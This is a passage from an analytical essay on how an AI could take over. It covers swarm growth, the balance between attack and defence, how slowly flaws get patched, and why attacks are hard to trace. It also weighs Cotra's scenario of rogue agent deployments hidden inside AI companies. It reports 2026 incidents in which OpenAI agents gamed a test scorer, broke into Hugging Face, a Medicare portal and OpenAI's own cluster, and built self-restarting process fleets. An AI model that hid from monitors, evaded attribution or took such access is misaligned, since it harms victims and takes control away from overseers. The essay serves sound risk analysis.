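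The value of r also varies from place to place. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, responding to Amodei's botnet warning, told Sabin that the internet consists of disparate networks and technologies, so a single takeover is hard to envision. A worm that depends on WeChat can't spread to systems that don't run it. AI agents are more flexible because they can look for a new flaw when they encounter an unfamiliar system, but they have to repeat the work of discovery each time.

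### Captured machines that pay for more attacks

If a swarm uses the machines it has captured to capture more, its size from week to week follows

N(t+1) = N(t)(1 + b − d).

N(t) is the number of machines in the swarm in week t, b is the share it gains each week, and d is the share it loses each week because owners clean their machines or switch them off. If b is 0.3, an invented value, the swarm grows about sixfold in ten weeks when d = 0.1 and shrinks to about a third of its size when d = 0.4. Defenders who cannot stop the break-ins can therefore still shrink the swarm by cleaning up machines faster than it spreads.

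This is compound growth rather than increasing returns. A swarm with twice as many machines gains twice as many each week, just as a bank account with twice the money earns twice the interest. Returns would increase only if b rose with size, perhaps because a larger swarm could run stronger models or do more research into new flaws.

Growth could also slow itself down. The swarm would use up the easiest targets, which lowers b. It would also become easier to notice as it used more traffic and electricity and more victims complained, which raises d. Suppose b stays at 0.3 while d starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.02 for every 10,000 machines. The swarm would spread very quickly at first but stop growing at 100,000 machines, where gains and losses are equal and it is still far from controlling the internet.

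### The cost of compute

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, thinks a swarm of AI agents would be easier to restrain than an ordinary botnet. He told Sabin that hijacked devices cost a botnet's owner little to run, but AI agents need a model and the compute to run it. The provider of a commercial model can watch the agents and cut them off, while agents using a model with freely downloadable weights have to pay for compute.

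The size of the models supports Lee's point. Analysts who study HACCAs estimate that the weights of a large open model take up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, at least 40,000 times the size of the program that spread the WannaCry worm. A hijacked router or security camera cannot run such a model. Gaming computers could perhaps run one together, but slowly and unreliably. Weak devices can still hide a swarm's traffic and carry out its commands while the model runs elsewhere. But they don't let the swarm run more copies of the model, so the machines in N are not all equally valuable.

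Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta who now runs a security start-up, is less reassured about compute. He told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, that a machine small enough for a bedroom can already run a model close to the frontier. He also expects that within 12 to 18 months a modest computer could run a model that automates network attacks fairly well. Saxe was talking about human criminals, who can buy and set up their own machines. A rogue AI would need someone to do that for it, or would have to hijack other people's machines. But if he is right about the trend, more computers will become worth hijacking each year.

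A swarm could also steal compute instead of paying for it, most easily by taking over the cloud accounts of companies that already use a lot. Cloud providers look for sudden jumps in use, so the swarm would probably lose these accounts quickly. Theft therefore saves money but raises d.

Even an AI that paid for its computing instead of stealing it might not be limited much by the cost. In AISI's tests, the fastest successful attack on the simulated network Zero Energy used about $50 of computing. If, for illustration, one attempt in 20 succeeded at that price, a swarm would break even by making $1,000 from each success. Criminals often demand far larger ransoms. But a real target might be better guarded, and the swarm would also have to collect the money and move it without getting caught. Lee's objection is weaker against a swarm that needs only enough compute to survive than against one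 trying to run on millions of machines. It does not apply to an AI that is still using its developer's hardware, since the developer pays the bill.

### When more effort favours the attacker

Defenders will also use AI, so attackers' returns depend on what happens when both sides grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied this with a model of zero-days. A system contains N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

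A × (N − D)/N,

as long as neither side's effort exceeds N. The table applies the formula to a system with 100 flaws and two sides that make equal efforts.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort by both mostly helps the attacker. Once each side has found half the flaws, further effort by both leaves the attacker with fewer flaws that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

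The simple version of the model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes to these assumptions did not overturn the basic mechanism. They also named four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern in any kind of conflict:

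- An attack fails wherever the defender has done everything possible at that point.
- With enough investment, the defender can do this at every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point that the defender has neglected.
- Success at one point gives the attacker some success overall, and failure at every point means failure overall.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. A warship can launch only so many interceptors at once before they get in each other's way, so larger arsenals on both sides will probably keep helping the attacker. Software is more promising for defenders because a program has a finite number of flaws.

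In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort by both sides. They thought the short-term result was unclear, because more effort alone would help attackers at first, but automated tools might also lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders. If each side finds 10 of 100 flaws at random, the attacker will have nine left on average after the defender fixes the ones it found, but if five of their finds are the same, the attacker will have only five. In the long run, Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to gain a decisive advantage if defenders could find the large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

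Defenders need to do better against takeover than against ordinary crime. When both sides find 90 of the 100 flaws, defenders are past the worst point, but the attacker still has nine flaws that the defenders missed, and one may be enough to break into a particular target. New code also keeps adding flaws, so defenders may never reach the bottom of the table.

### How fast people fix the flaws AI finds

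One practical difficulty with Garfinkel and Dafoe's first condition is that a flaw a defender has found is still useful to an attacker until somebody writes a patch and people install it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) accounts for time by modelling a race between an attacker trying to find and exploit a flaw and a defender trying to find and neutralise it. The attacker's chance of winning is the attacker's rate divided by the sum of both rates. With invented averages of 100 days for the attacker and 25 for the defender, the attacker wins 20% of the time. If AI makes both four times faster, the attacker's chance stays at 20%. If it makes only the attacker four times faster, that chance rises to 50%.

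The best public data on how quickly defenders fix flaws come from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November. Maintainers, the programmers who look after such projects, had released patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave the totals on 22 May as 1,596 reports and 97 patches, or about 6%. Between those dates the share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500, because Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day while maintainers patched about three.

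The 12% figure makes the maintainers look slower than they are. Many of the reports were recent, and more than 3,000 were sent without an independent check, so some may describe flaws that don't exist. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts even fewer fixes: 217, with only 15 between 8 September and 2 November. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only the flaws that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, whereas the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. The larger number is therefore the better measure of how many flaws have a remedy. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

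The delay comes mainly from the limited human capacity to sort, report and patch flaws, which Anthropic describes as the bottleneck. By November, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Without such checks, maintainers have to sort the findings themselves. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

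AI may eventually write the patches too, but it is not yet reliable enough to do so alone. In a study co-authored by Keith Hoodlet, about half of AI-written patches failed. He discusses the study with Bressers (2026) in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

Smaller efforts have gone better. Cornelißen runs a service that uses AI to look for flaws and checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% of the flaws now have fixes. Large organisations can also use AI on their own products. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them as highly severe, equal to almost a fifth of the number of such flaws it fixed in all of 2025. The slow rate on Anthropic's dashboard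 may therefore be due more to overstretched volunteers than to limits on what well-funded defenders can do.

A released patch protects only the people who install it, and it can put everyone else in more danger. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. The Russian-speaking hackers whom Google described in November built their system around this idea. As attackers get faster at this, people have less time to install each patch.

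So far, attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck credits the company with 442 publicly catalogued flaws and has identified attacks using only two of them. This is mildly reassuring, but the count leaves out flaws that attackers found themselves and kept secret.

VulnCheck also criticises Anthropic because 1,654 of its findings were duplicates. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, duplicates could be a good sign for defenders, who benefit when different searchers find the same flaws. That depends on how many came from independent searchers and how many from Anthropic's own repeated scans, and the total doesn't separate the two.

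### The balance between attack and defence

The balance between attackers and defenders depends on more than software flaws. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, along with 48 claims about the general character of cyber conflict. He then considered how AI might change each of them and identified 44 expected effects. He concluded that the subject has too many sides for a single answer.

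Several arguments on Lohn's list concern scale, with some favoring attackers and others favoring defenders. An attacker needs only one success and can choose the victim and the moment. But there are more defenders than attackers, defenders can watch their own networks, and an attacker has to get through every layer of protection. Lohn wrote in April 2025, a year before Mythos Preview, and called his assessments preliminary. His list still shows that AI can strengthen both sides at once, so evidence of better hacking is not enough to tell which side gains more.

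Saxe thinks defenders have gained more so far. He told ChinaTalk that they have fixed tens of thousands of flaws with AI's help, while attackers still rely mostly on deceiving people and on flaws that are already public. His total is far larger than the one on Anthropic's dashboard, but the dashboard leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Saxe also expects AI to relieve a long-standing shortage of people to monitor networks, since even the largest technology companies have only dozens of them. Defenders would then find intruders sooner, which would raise d in the growth formula.

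Better defence may give attackers more reason to invest. In the economic model of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an attacker's AI makes existing defences less effective, so it is worth more when there are more defences to weaken. The model also assumes diminishing returns, so each extra unit of the attacker's AI weakens those defences less than the one before. Under that assumption, a swarm could not overwhelm a well-protected target just by adding copies, although it might by discovering a new kind of attack.

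For a takeover, the timing of these changes could matter more than the final balance. A swarm that kept gaining 30% and losing 10% of its machines each week would grow about 13,000-fold in a year. It would almost certainly slow down long before that, as it ran out of easy targets and attracted attention. But if defenders took several years to reach the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve that favours them, an AI that needed only enough machines to be hard to shut down might already have them.

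## Anonymity and the difficulty of tracing an attack to an AI

A small swarm needs time to grow, and premise 4 is that it would have that time because its hacking could go untraced for long enough. "Untraced" can mean several things. An investigator who notices something odd on a network faces four questions:

- Was there an intrusion?
- Which machine did it come from?
- Who directed it?
- Was the actor an AI acting on its own?

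Each fact learned about an attack makes a different response possible. A victim who knows there was an intrusion can remove the intruder. Someone who knows where the intruder's software runs can get that machine switched off. A government has to know who ordered the attack before it can punish anyone, and it can recognise the start of an AI takeover only if it knows that no human ordered the attack.

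### Attribution by degrees

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes tracing a cyberattack as a gradual process with three levels, not the yes-or-no matter many people assume it to be. On the technical level, investigators ask how the intruder got in, which they can often learn from log files and code. On the operational level, they work out what kind of operation it was and compare explanations. On the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. Investigators tend to be less certain at each successive level, because they can rarely determine a motive from code.

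Log files may be enough to show that an intrusion happened, and sometimes which machine was behind it. Finding out who directed it usually takes evidence from outside the network. In 1998, American investigators discovered Moonlight Maze, a large espionage campaign against government agencies and universities. They attributed it to Russia with reasonable certainty only after adding evidence from intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings.

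According to Rid and Buchanan, how well an attack can be attributed depends on the time and resources available and on the attacker's skill. Governments devote the most resources to tracing the attacks that do the most damage, and a victim may barely investigate a breach that seems harmless. An AI that stole a little from many places would probably face less scrutiny than one that shut down a power grid. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for the early stages of a takeover, when the AI is gathering resources.

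Many of the clues in Rid and Buchanan's cases came from human habits. American prosecutors noted that a group of accused Chinese hackers kept Shanghai office hours and switched off their systems at lunchtime. An AI with no human operators would leave fewer clues of this kind. Still, Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that a lot of significant cyber activity has been attributed. Those attributions mostly concern operations run by people, and they can't include operations that nobody noticed.

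### Why exposure would cost an AI more than a state

A state can survive having its hacking exposed. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report that tied a hacking group called APT1 to a unit of the Chinese army. The hacking it described stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until nearly 160 days after the report, according to Rid and Buchanan. China still had the staff, buildings and budget to continue hacking.

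An AI in the early stages of a takeover would have no such reserves. If it still ran on its developer's machines, the developer could shut it down within days of discovery. OpenAI shut down the main model behind the Hugging Face attack within five days of linking the attack to its own tests, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

Premise 4 requires the AI to stay hidden only until it is running on hardware that nobody could switch off. Getting there might take weeks or years, depending on how much hardware it needs and how well guarded that hardware is.

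### When others take the blame

Attribution is also central to deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to punish the attacker. The threat of shutdown might deter an AI acting for itself, but nobody could make that threat without knowing that the AI existed.

Investigators might mistake an AI for a criminal or a foreign government, because those are the attackers they know. Rid and Buchanan give a hypothetical example of this kind of bias, in which Saudi investigators find that a few Saudi Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might be tempted to assume that Iran had ordered the attack, even if the evidence did not fully support this. A government could similarly blame an AI's attack on another government it was already in conflict with, and might retaliate.

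*Honing Cyber Attribution* explains that states can hide their part in an attack by delegating it to non-state agents, and that standard attribution methods can produce false positives. An accused government would therefore struggle to prove that it had not hired someone, so a denial might not help. A guilty government could also blame a runaway AI for its own attack. In a crisis, leaders may have to decide how to respond before investigators have finished. Analysts who study HACCAs consider this especially dangerous if an attack accidentally reaches systems connected to nuclear weapons.

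Misplaced blame would not necessarily help the AI. Two governments focused on each other might overlook the AI, but a serious attack brings in the best investigators and gives everyone a reason to search their networks.

### Two cases by date

The dates of two intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026 give some idea of how long each step can take.

| Event | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
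|---|---|---|
| The attack begins | Agents reach the internet on 8 July and enter Hugging Face on 11 July | 18 June |
| The victim learns of it | By 13 July, through its own monitoring | 10 September, when OpenAI sends an email |
| OpenAI notices | 19 July | Mid-August |
| Responsibility is established | 20 July, made public on 21 July | Mid-August, made public by 24 September |

Hugging Face needed about two days to notice the intruders and lock them out, which is quick by human standards but slow compared with the speed at which an AI can act. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July, about 94% of them before the 13th.

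OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not have to stop. Another alert followed on 5 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

The alert on 19 July came from agents in a separate test, which had broken into OpenAI's own systems with keys left behind by the earlier attack. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files it had preserved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's records also contained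 the name of an OpenAI server.

In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to a system of autonomous agents. It did not know which model they used, but suggested it was either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or a freely downloadable model without any. Either would suggest deliberate misuse, but the agents came from a developer's own test. Hugging Face could tell that software was making the decisions, but not whether a human had wanted the attack. As more criminals and governments use AI agents, signs of automation will become even weaker evidence that an AI is acting for itself.

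People can disagree about whether AI agents were truly rogue even when they know where the agents came from. Limbago (2026), in *When AI Escapes*, reports a continuing debate of this kind. Some people emphasise that the agents got around their guardrails to enter a network without permission. Others see a failure of governance, in which the agents gamed a system as its human designers had defined it.

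The Medicare case took longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for statistics about Australia's public health insurance and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). The company discovered the breach in mid-August, during a review of older activity prompted by the Hugging Face attack.

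OpenAI then took almost four more weeks to tell the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. An official read it the next day, and Australia's signals intelligence agency heard about it on 15 September. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

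The attack was therefore easier to trace than the 84 days suggest. For about two months, nobody seems to have known that there was anything to trace. Once OpenAI looked, it could work from its own records, and the rest of the delay came from communication.

Other intrusions also took months to come to light. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI agents made roughly 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, and independent researchers revealed the edits on 4 September. A week later, OpenAI confirmed an attack on the software service RubyGems that had happened two months before the one on Hugging Face.

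These delays support premise 4 for periods of weeks or a few months. They are weaker evidence of how long an AI attempting a takeover could hide. A system trying to avoid human investigators might stay hidden longer than agents that were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. But an AI that had to find its own hardware, instead of running on its developer's, would have more to hide.

### Stopping an AI without identifying it

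Defenders can remove an intruder without identifying it. Hugging Face removed the agents, rebuilt the affected machines and informed the police before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. It also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the attack data because they did not distinguish defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own machines.

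Publicity can also end a hacking campaign without identifying who is behind it. Rid and Buchanan describe two espionage campaigns, MiniDuke and Icefog, that disappeared after the security company Kaspersky exposed them in 2013 without naming even a suspected country.

An AI that lost access to one victim's computers could keep running on machines elsewhere, but people could shut it down if they found those machines. A cloud company that noticed stolen payment details, for example, could close the account without learning that its customer was an AI. An AI would therefore have to hide its location as well as its identity.

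Renting a server leaves registration details and logs with the company that owns it, and payments leave records with banks or other firms. An AI that ran many copies of a large model would leave more of these records than a human hacker, because it would need far more machines.

AI providers also keep logs of what their models do. OpenAI could investigate the Medicare breach two months later partly because it had these logs. But logs help only if somebody reads them and acts, as the alert of 27 June shows. Logs offer little help against an AI that runs a freely downloadable model on its own hardware, and an AI working inside the company that developed it might be able to tamper with them.

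### How a small weekly risk adds up

A long campaign also gives an intruder more chances to make a mistake, and Rid and Buchanan point out that a single mistake can be enough to expose an operation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left logs on a sandbox, and the company used them to reconstruct the agents' actions, according to an extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

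If an AI has the same chance p of discovery every week, its chance of discovery within n weeks is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table applies this formula to four invented values of p.

| Chance of discovery each week | Within 13 weeks | Within 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 12% | 41% |
| 2% | 23% | 65% |
| 5% | 49% | 93% |

An AI with a 2% risk of discovery each week has only about a one-in-three chance of staying hidden for a year. The risk rises as the AI adds intrusions. One intrusion with a weekly risk of 0.5% has a 23% chance of discovery within a year. With ten such intrusions, the chance that defenders discover at least one is 93%, if the risks are independent.

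However, defenders can discover an intrusion without tracing it to an AI. Suppose they discover something in 2% of weeks, but only 30% of those discoveries lead them to the AI, and after the others it carries on elsewhere. The chance of tracing it is then 0.6% per week and 27% over a year, compared with 65% if every discovery led to the AI.

The real risk would change over time. It could rise as the swarm grew and victims compared notes, or fall if the AI became more careful. Too few cases are known to estimate it. Even at 5% a week, an intrusion would have a 54% chance of lasting 12 weeks, the time that passed before Australia heard about the Medicare breach. Whatever the weekly risk, an AI that could reach safety in three months would run a much smaller total risk than one that needed a year. An AI that began inside its developer, with a lot of hardware already available, might need less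 time and fewer intrusions.

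## Taking control of the AI developer from inside

An AI that escapes onto the internet leaves machines built to run it and has to find others, whose owners might notice it. For this reason, some writers now expect the decisive intrusion to happen inside the AI company. The AI would try to secretly run copies of itself there and keep them running while the company trained stronger models.

### What the company already has

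Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, has made this case in the most detail. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, she argues that the newest models are in the best place in the world to gain power. Compute is much easier to get inside the AI company than outside, because the company has a huge supply and an employee's access may be enough to use some of it. Her interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to own most of the world's compute from 2028. If he is right, an AI that controlled both companies would have little need to hijack anyone else's computers.

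The model weights are there too, so an AI that stays does not have to get a very large file past the company's defences.

Cotra's argument depends most on the fact that the company also trains the next model. An escaped copy would probably stay as capable as when it left. After a year at the rate of progress AISI measured, it would face models that can handle cyber tasks about six times as long as it can. A group of agents inside the company could try to recruit each new model. Cotra thinks AIs may also have reasons to run copies outside the company, but she considers the hidden ones inside most likely to lead to a full takeover.

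A large drawback of staying inside is that one company controls all the machines and can switch them off, whereas a botnet's machines belong to thousands of people who would have to act separately. An AI inside the company would therefore have to stay hidden until it could prevent a shutdown.

### Cotra's argument step by step

Cotra set out her scenario in an essay in August 2026, just after METR and Redwood Research published their findings. It has four steps:

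1. Agents establish a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company.
2. They recruit later and stronger models.
3. They gain control over more and more of the company's work.
4. Governments and militaries come to depend on the company's AI, which lets the agents seize hard power.

The first step could start from a very limited motive. In July, each agent had a task and a computing budget set by a human, and the agents worried constantly about running out. Cotra thinks that if one of them had found an easy way to launch more agents, the group would probably have used it to get help with cheating. The new agents would have had no human supervisor and no test to finish. Cotra suggests that keeping itself running could gradually become such a group's main activity.

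The group would not need much compute at first. Cotra mentions 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents, a small enough share that people might not notice. For comparison, OpenAI put together 10,000 agents to solve a single mathematical problem, Navier–Stokes, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

In the second step, the group grows stronger without doing its own research. Cotra says that companies train new models every few weeks. The rogue agents would try to make each new model loyal to the group, and the stronger recruits would make the deployment larger and harder to remove.

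The third step relies on companies already wanting to hand AI research to AI as fast as possible. The rogue group might come to influence any task that people hand over. Cotra also expects the handover to help hide the group's activity, because there would be too much AI activity for people to follow most of it closely. Eventually the group could control the company's operations and the development of its future models.

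By the fourth step, countries would need the company's AI to stay competitive, including in war. Cotra imagines AI systems planning battles and controlling drones, which would give whoever controls the models a way to use physical force.

Hacking matters most in the first step of this scenario. In the second and third, people supply the compute, train the models and hand over the work, much as OpenBrain does for Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. Even the first step might not require hacking if the company lets its agents start other agents during ordinary work, because a rogue deployment could then begin with permissions the agents already have. How much hacking would help in that step depends on how tightly the company restricts its own AI.

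### "More than 50% of the way"

Compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, Cotra wrote, the Hugging Face incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that begins with taking control of the AI company. A reward hack is a way of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In a typical early case, a single agent edited a test or opened a forbidden answer file. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her assessment.

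The figure places the incident on an imagined scale from small cheats to a takeover, and does not mean a 50% chance of takeover. Cotra judges how far along the scale the incident falls by how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their aims were, and how much they deceived. None of these has an agreed unit, so Cotra, who had studied the records, is using the number to express alarm, and it can't be used in calculations.

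In her essay, Cotra expects that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be capable of the first step, establishing a lasting rogue deployment. They would also need a motive, which she thinks could come from another jump in behaviour like the last one. She gives no date for the takeover itself. In the interview, she says she has a wide range of dates for when AI will outperform human experts across the board.

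Cotra qualifies her six-month estimate by noting that a dramatic improvement in company security could delay the step, and that she lacks the expertise and inside view to judge exactly how difficult it would be. Since METR had already judged small, fragile rogue deployments plausible early in 2026, her estimate is mainly about how long such a deployment could last.

### How far the agents got inside OpenAI

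The agents' attack on OpenAI is more relevant to this argument than their attack on Hugging Face. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents gained full administrator access to a cluster of research computers that supported the virtual machines in which OpenAI's models work. OpenAI says the agents also reached cloud secrets, the credentials that programs use to log in to cloud services.

The independent investigators can say little about this, because the period they studied ended on 13 July. OpenAI examined the later events with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, but has published only a brief account. Patel wrote that the public evidence did not rule out a lasting rogue deployment inside OpenAI after 12 July, or the theft of model weights. Platformer quotes him as doubting that either had happened, because the consequences would have been obvious by then.

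The July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, so one would expect the consequences to be obvious. Patel's reasoning would be much less reassuring if the agents were trying to go unnoticed.

In the interview, Patel also points out that at Hugging Face the agents built a fleet of processes that restarted itself across 11 machines, and the company had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters. This shows the agents could make their access hard to remove. But the model itself was still running at OpenAI, so the fleet was not the kind of rogue deployment that matters for Cotra's first step. She says that during the period she studied, the agents lacked the permissions to launch more copies of themselves. They might have had those permissions later, after the break-in at the cluster.

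### Objections to the scenario

Readers of Cotra's essay asked how the takeover would physically happen. One listed seven possibilities, including nanotechnology, a sudden robot coup, a biological agent and nuclear weapons, and objected that most of them would not be available within six months. That objection misreads Cotra's estimate, which covers only the rogue deployment. On 30 August she added an explanation of the later steps, saying that governments and militaries may fully depend on the company's AI by the time the agents control it. The scenario is much less precise about the world outside the company than about the company itself. It explains why the agents might have access to physical force, but not how they would use it or why commanders would have kept no way to stop them.

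Another objection concerns motive. A score-seeking model tries to get a high score from whatever is grading it, regardless of instructions or side effects. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog accepts score-seeking as a plausible explanation of the incident but points out that it is inferred from behaviour. The reader calls the path from score-seeking to lasting power-seeking and takeover "a coherent threat model" but says the incident does not establish it.

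This is right as a judgement of the evidence. An agent whose aims end with its test has no reason to wait months for a stronger model to join it. The August findings weaken the objection a little, because agents also collected resources for general use and helped others when this did nothing for their own tasks. Cotra also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that, according to OpenAI's report, agents based on a different model found the earlier message board on 19 July and built on what they read there. They eventually loaded altered target programs, which the investigators had not seen the first agents do. But the later agents were building on a way to cheat on a test, and all of this happened within days, so it is not evidence of a lasting aim to gain power.

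The reader was responding to an essay on the same blog that takes a middle position and was written before the full reports came out. Its writers argue that models like these could not be trusted to develop their own successors. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist and one of the three investigators, gave feedback on the essay. Redwood Research warns that, if nothing changes, the misalignment behind the attack "will launch recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI. Score-seeking models might eventually attempt a takeover themselves, because removing humans from power could become the most reliable way to get a high score.

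But the essay treats score-seekers as less of a worry than schemers, which are models that hide their misalignment to pursue a long-term aim. It considers score-seekers less likely to collude or to sabotage later safety work. Because they also care little about getting caught afterwards, people would probably receive more warnings. This casts doubt on Cotra's second step in particular, since recruiting future models requires both collusion and patience.

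Recruitment would also be risky for the agents, because any model they approached might expose them, and this risk adds up as new models arrive. As an invented example, suppose a new model arrives every three weeks, or about 17 times a year, and each one independently has a 10% chance of exposing the deployment. The deployment then has a 17% chance of surviving one year and a 3% chance of surviving two. If each model has only a 1% chance of exposing it, those chances rise to 84% and 71%. Cotra accepts that slower progress would give people more opportunities to notice a deployment, but she does not think it is obvious that they would notice it. On these numbers, extra time would help them a great deal if models are fairly likely to report what they see, but only modestly if they are not.

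Some of the July agents refused to take part in the attack, but Platformer notes that investigators found only three to six that even briefly considered alerting a human, and none of them did. The July agents were mostly copies of one model, so it is less surprising that they made the same choice. Patel suggests that an independently developed model would be more likely to expose a conspiracy. Cotra replies that freely downloadable models will be too far behind the newest ones to keep them in check.

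### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let work resume case by case under stricter controls. It also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI estimates this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

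On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026), the company will not resume training the model involved and plans a fresh run instead.

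OpenAI has since removed live internet access from frontier training, and its models now work with a stored version of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). The company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. Their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It is better for OpenAI to find such gaps than for a rogue agent to do so, but the results suggest that others may remain.

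To stop models faster, OpenAI built a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts this output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system goes down. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. If staff had decided to stop the September run as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended about 16 minutes after the first successful question.

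OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says the company now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI also wants to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents should ideally become full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments from evidence like those in aviation, but describes this as a goal the company has not yet reached.

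### What the changes do to the argument

OpenAI's measures mainly make Cotra's first step harder, because a system that tracks every research job is well suited to finding unauthorised ones. The halt might also stop a deployment that nobody had identified, if the company were willing to halt everything on the machines the system covers. Nobody can halt a botnet this way. If these changes amount to the dramatic improvement Cotra mentioned, her six-month estimate is too short for OpenAI, though it may still be right for a company with weaker security.

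Training agents without internet access protects less against this scenario than against an escape. Agents trying to take over the company need access to its internal systems, and they can seek it without reaching the outside world.

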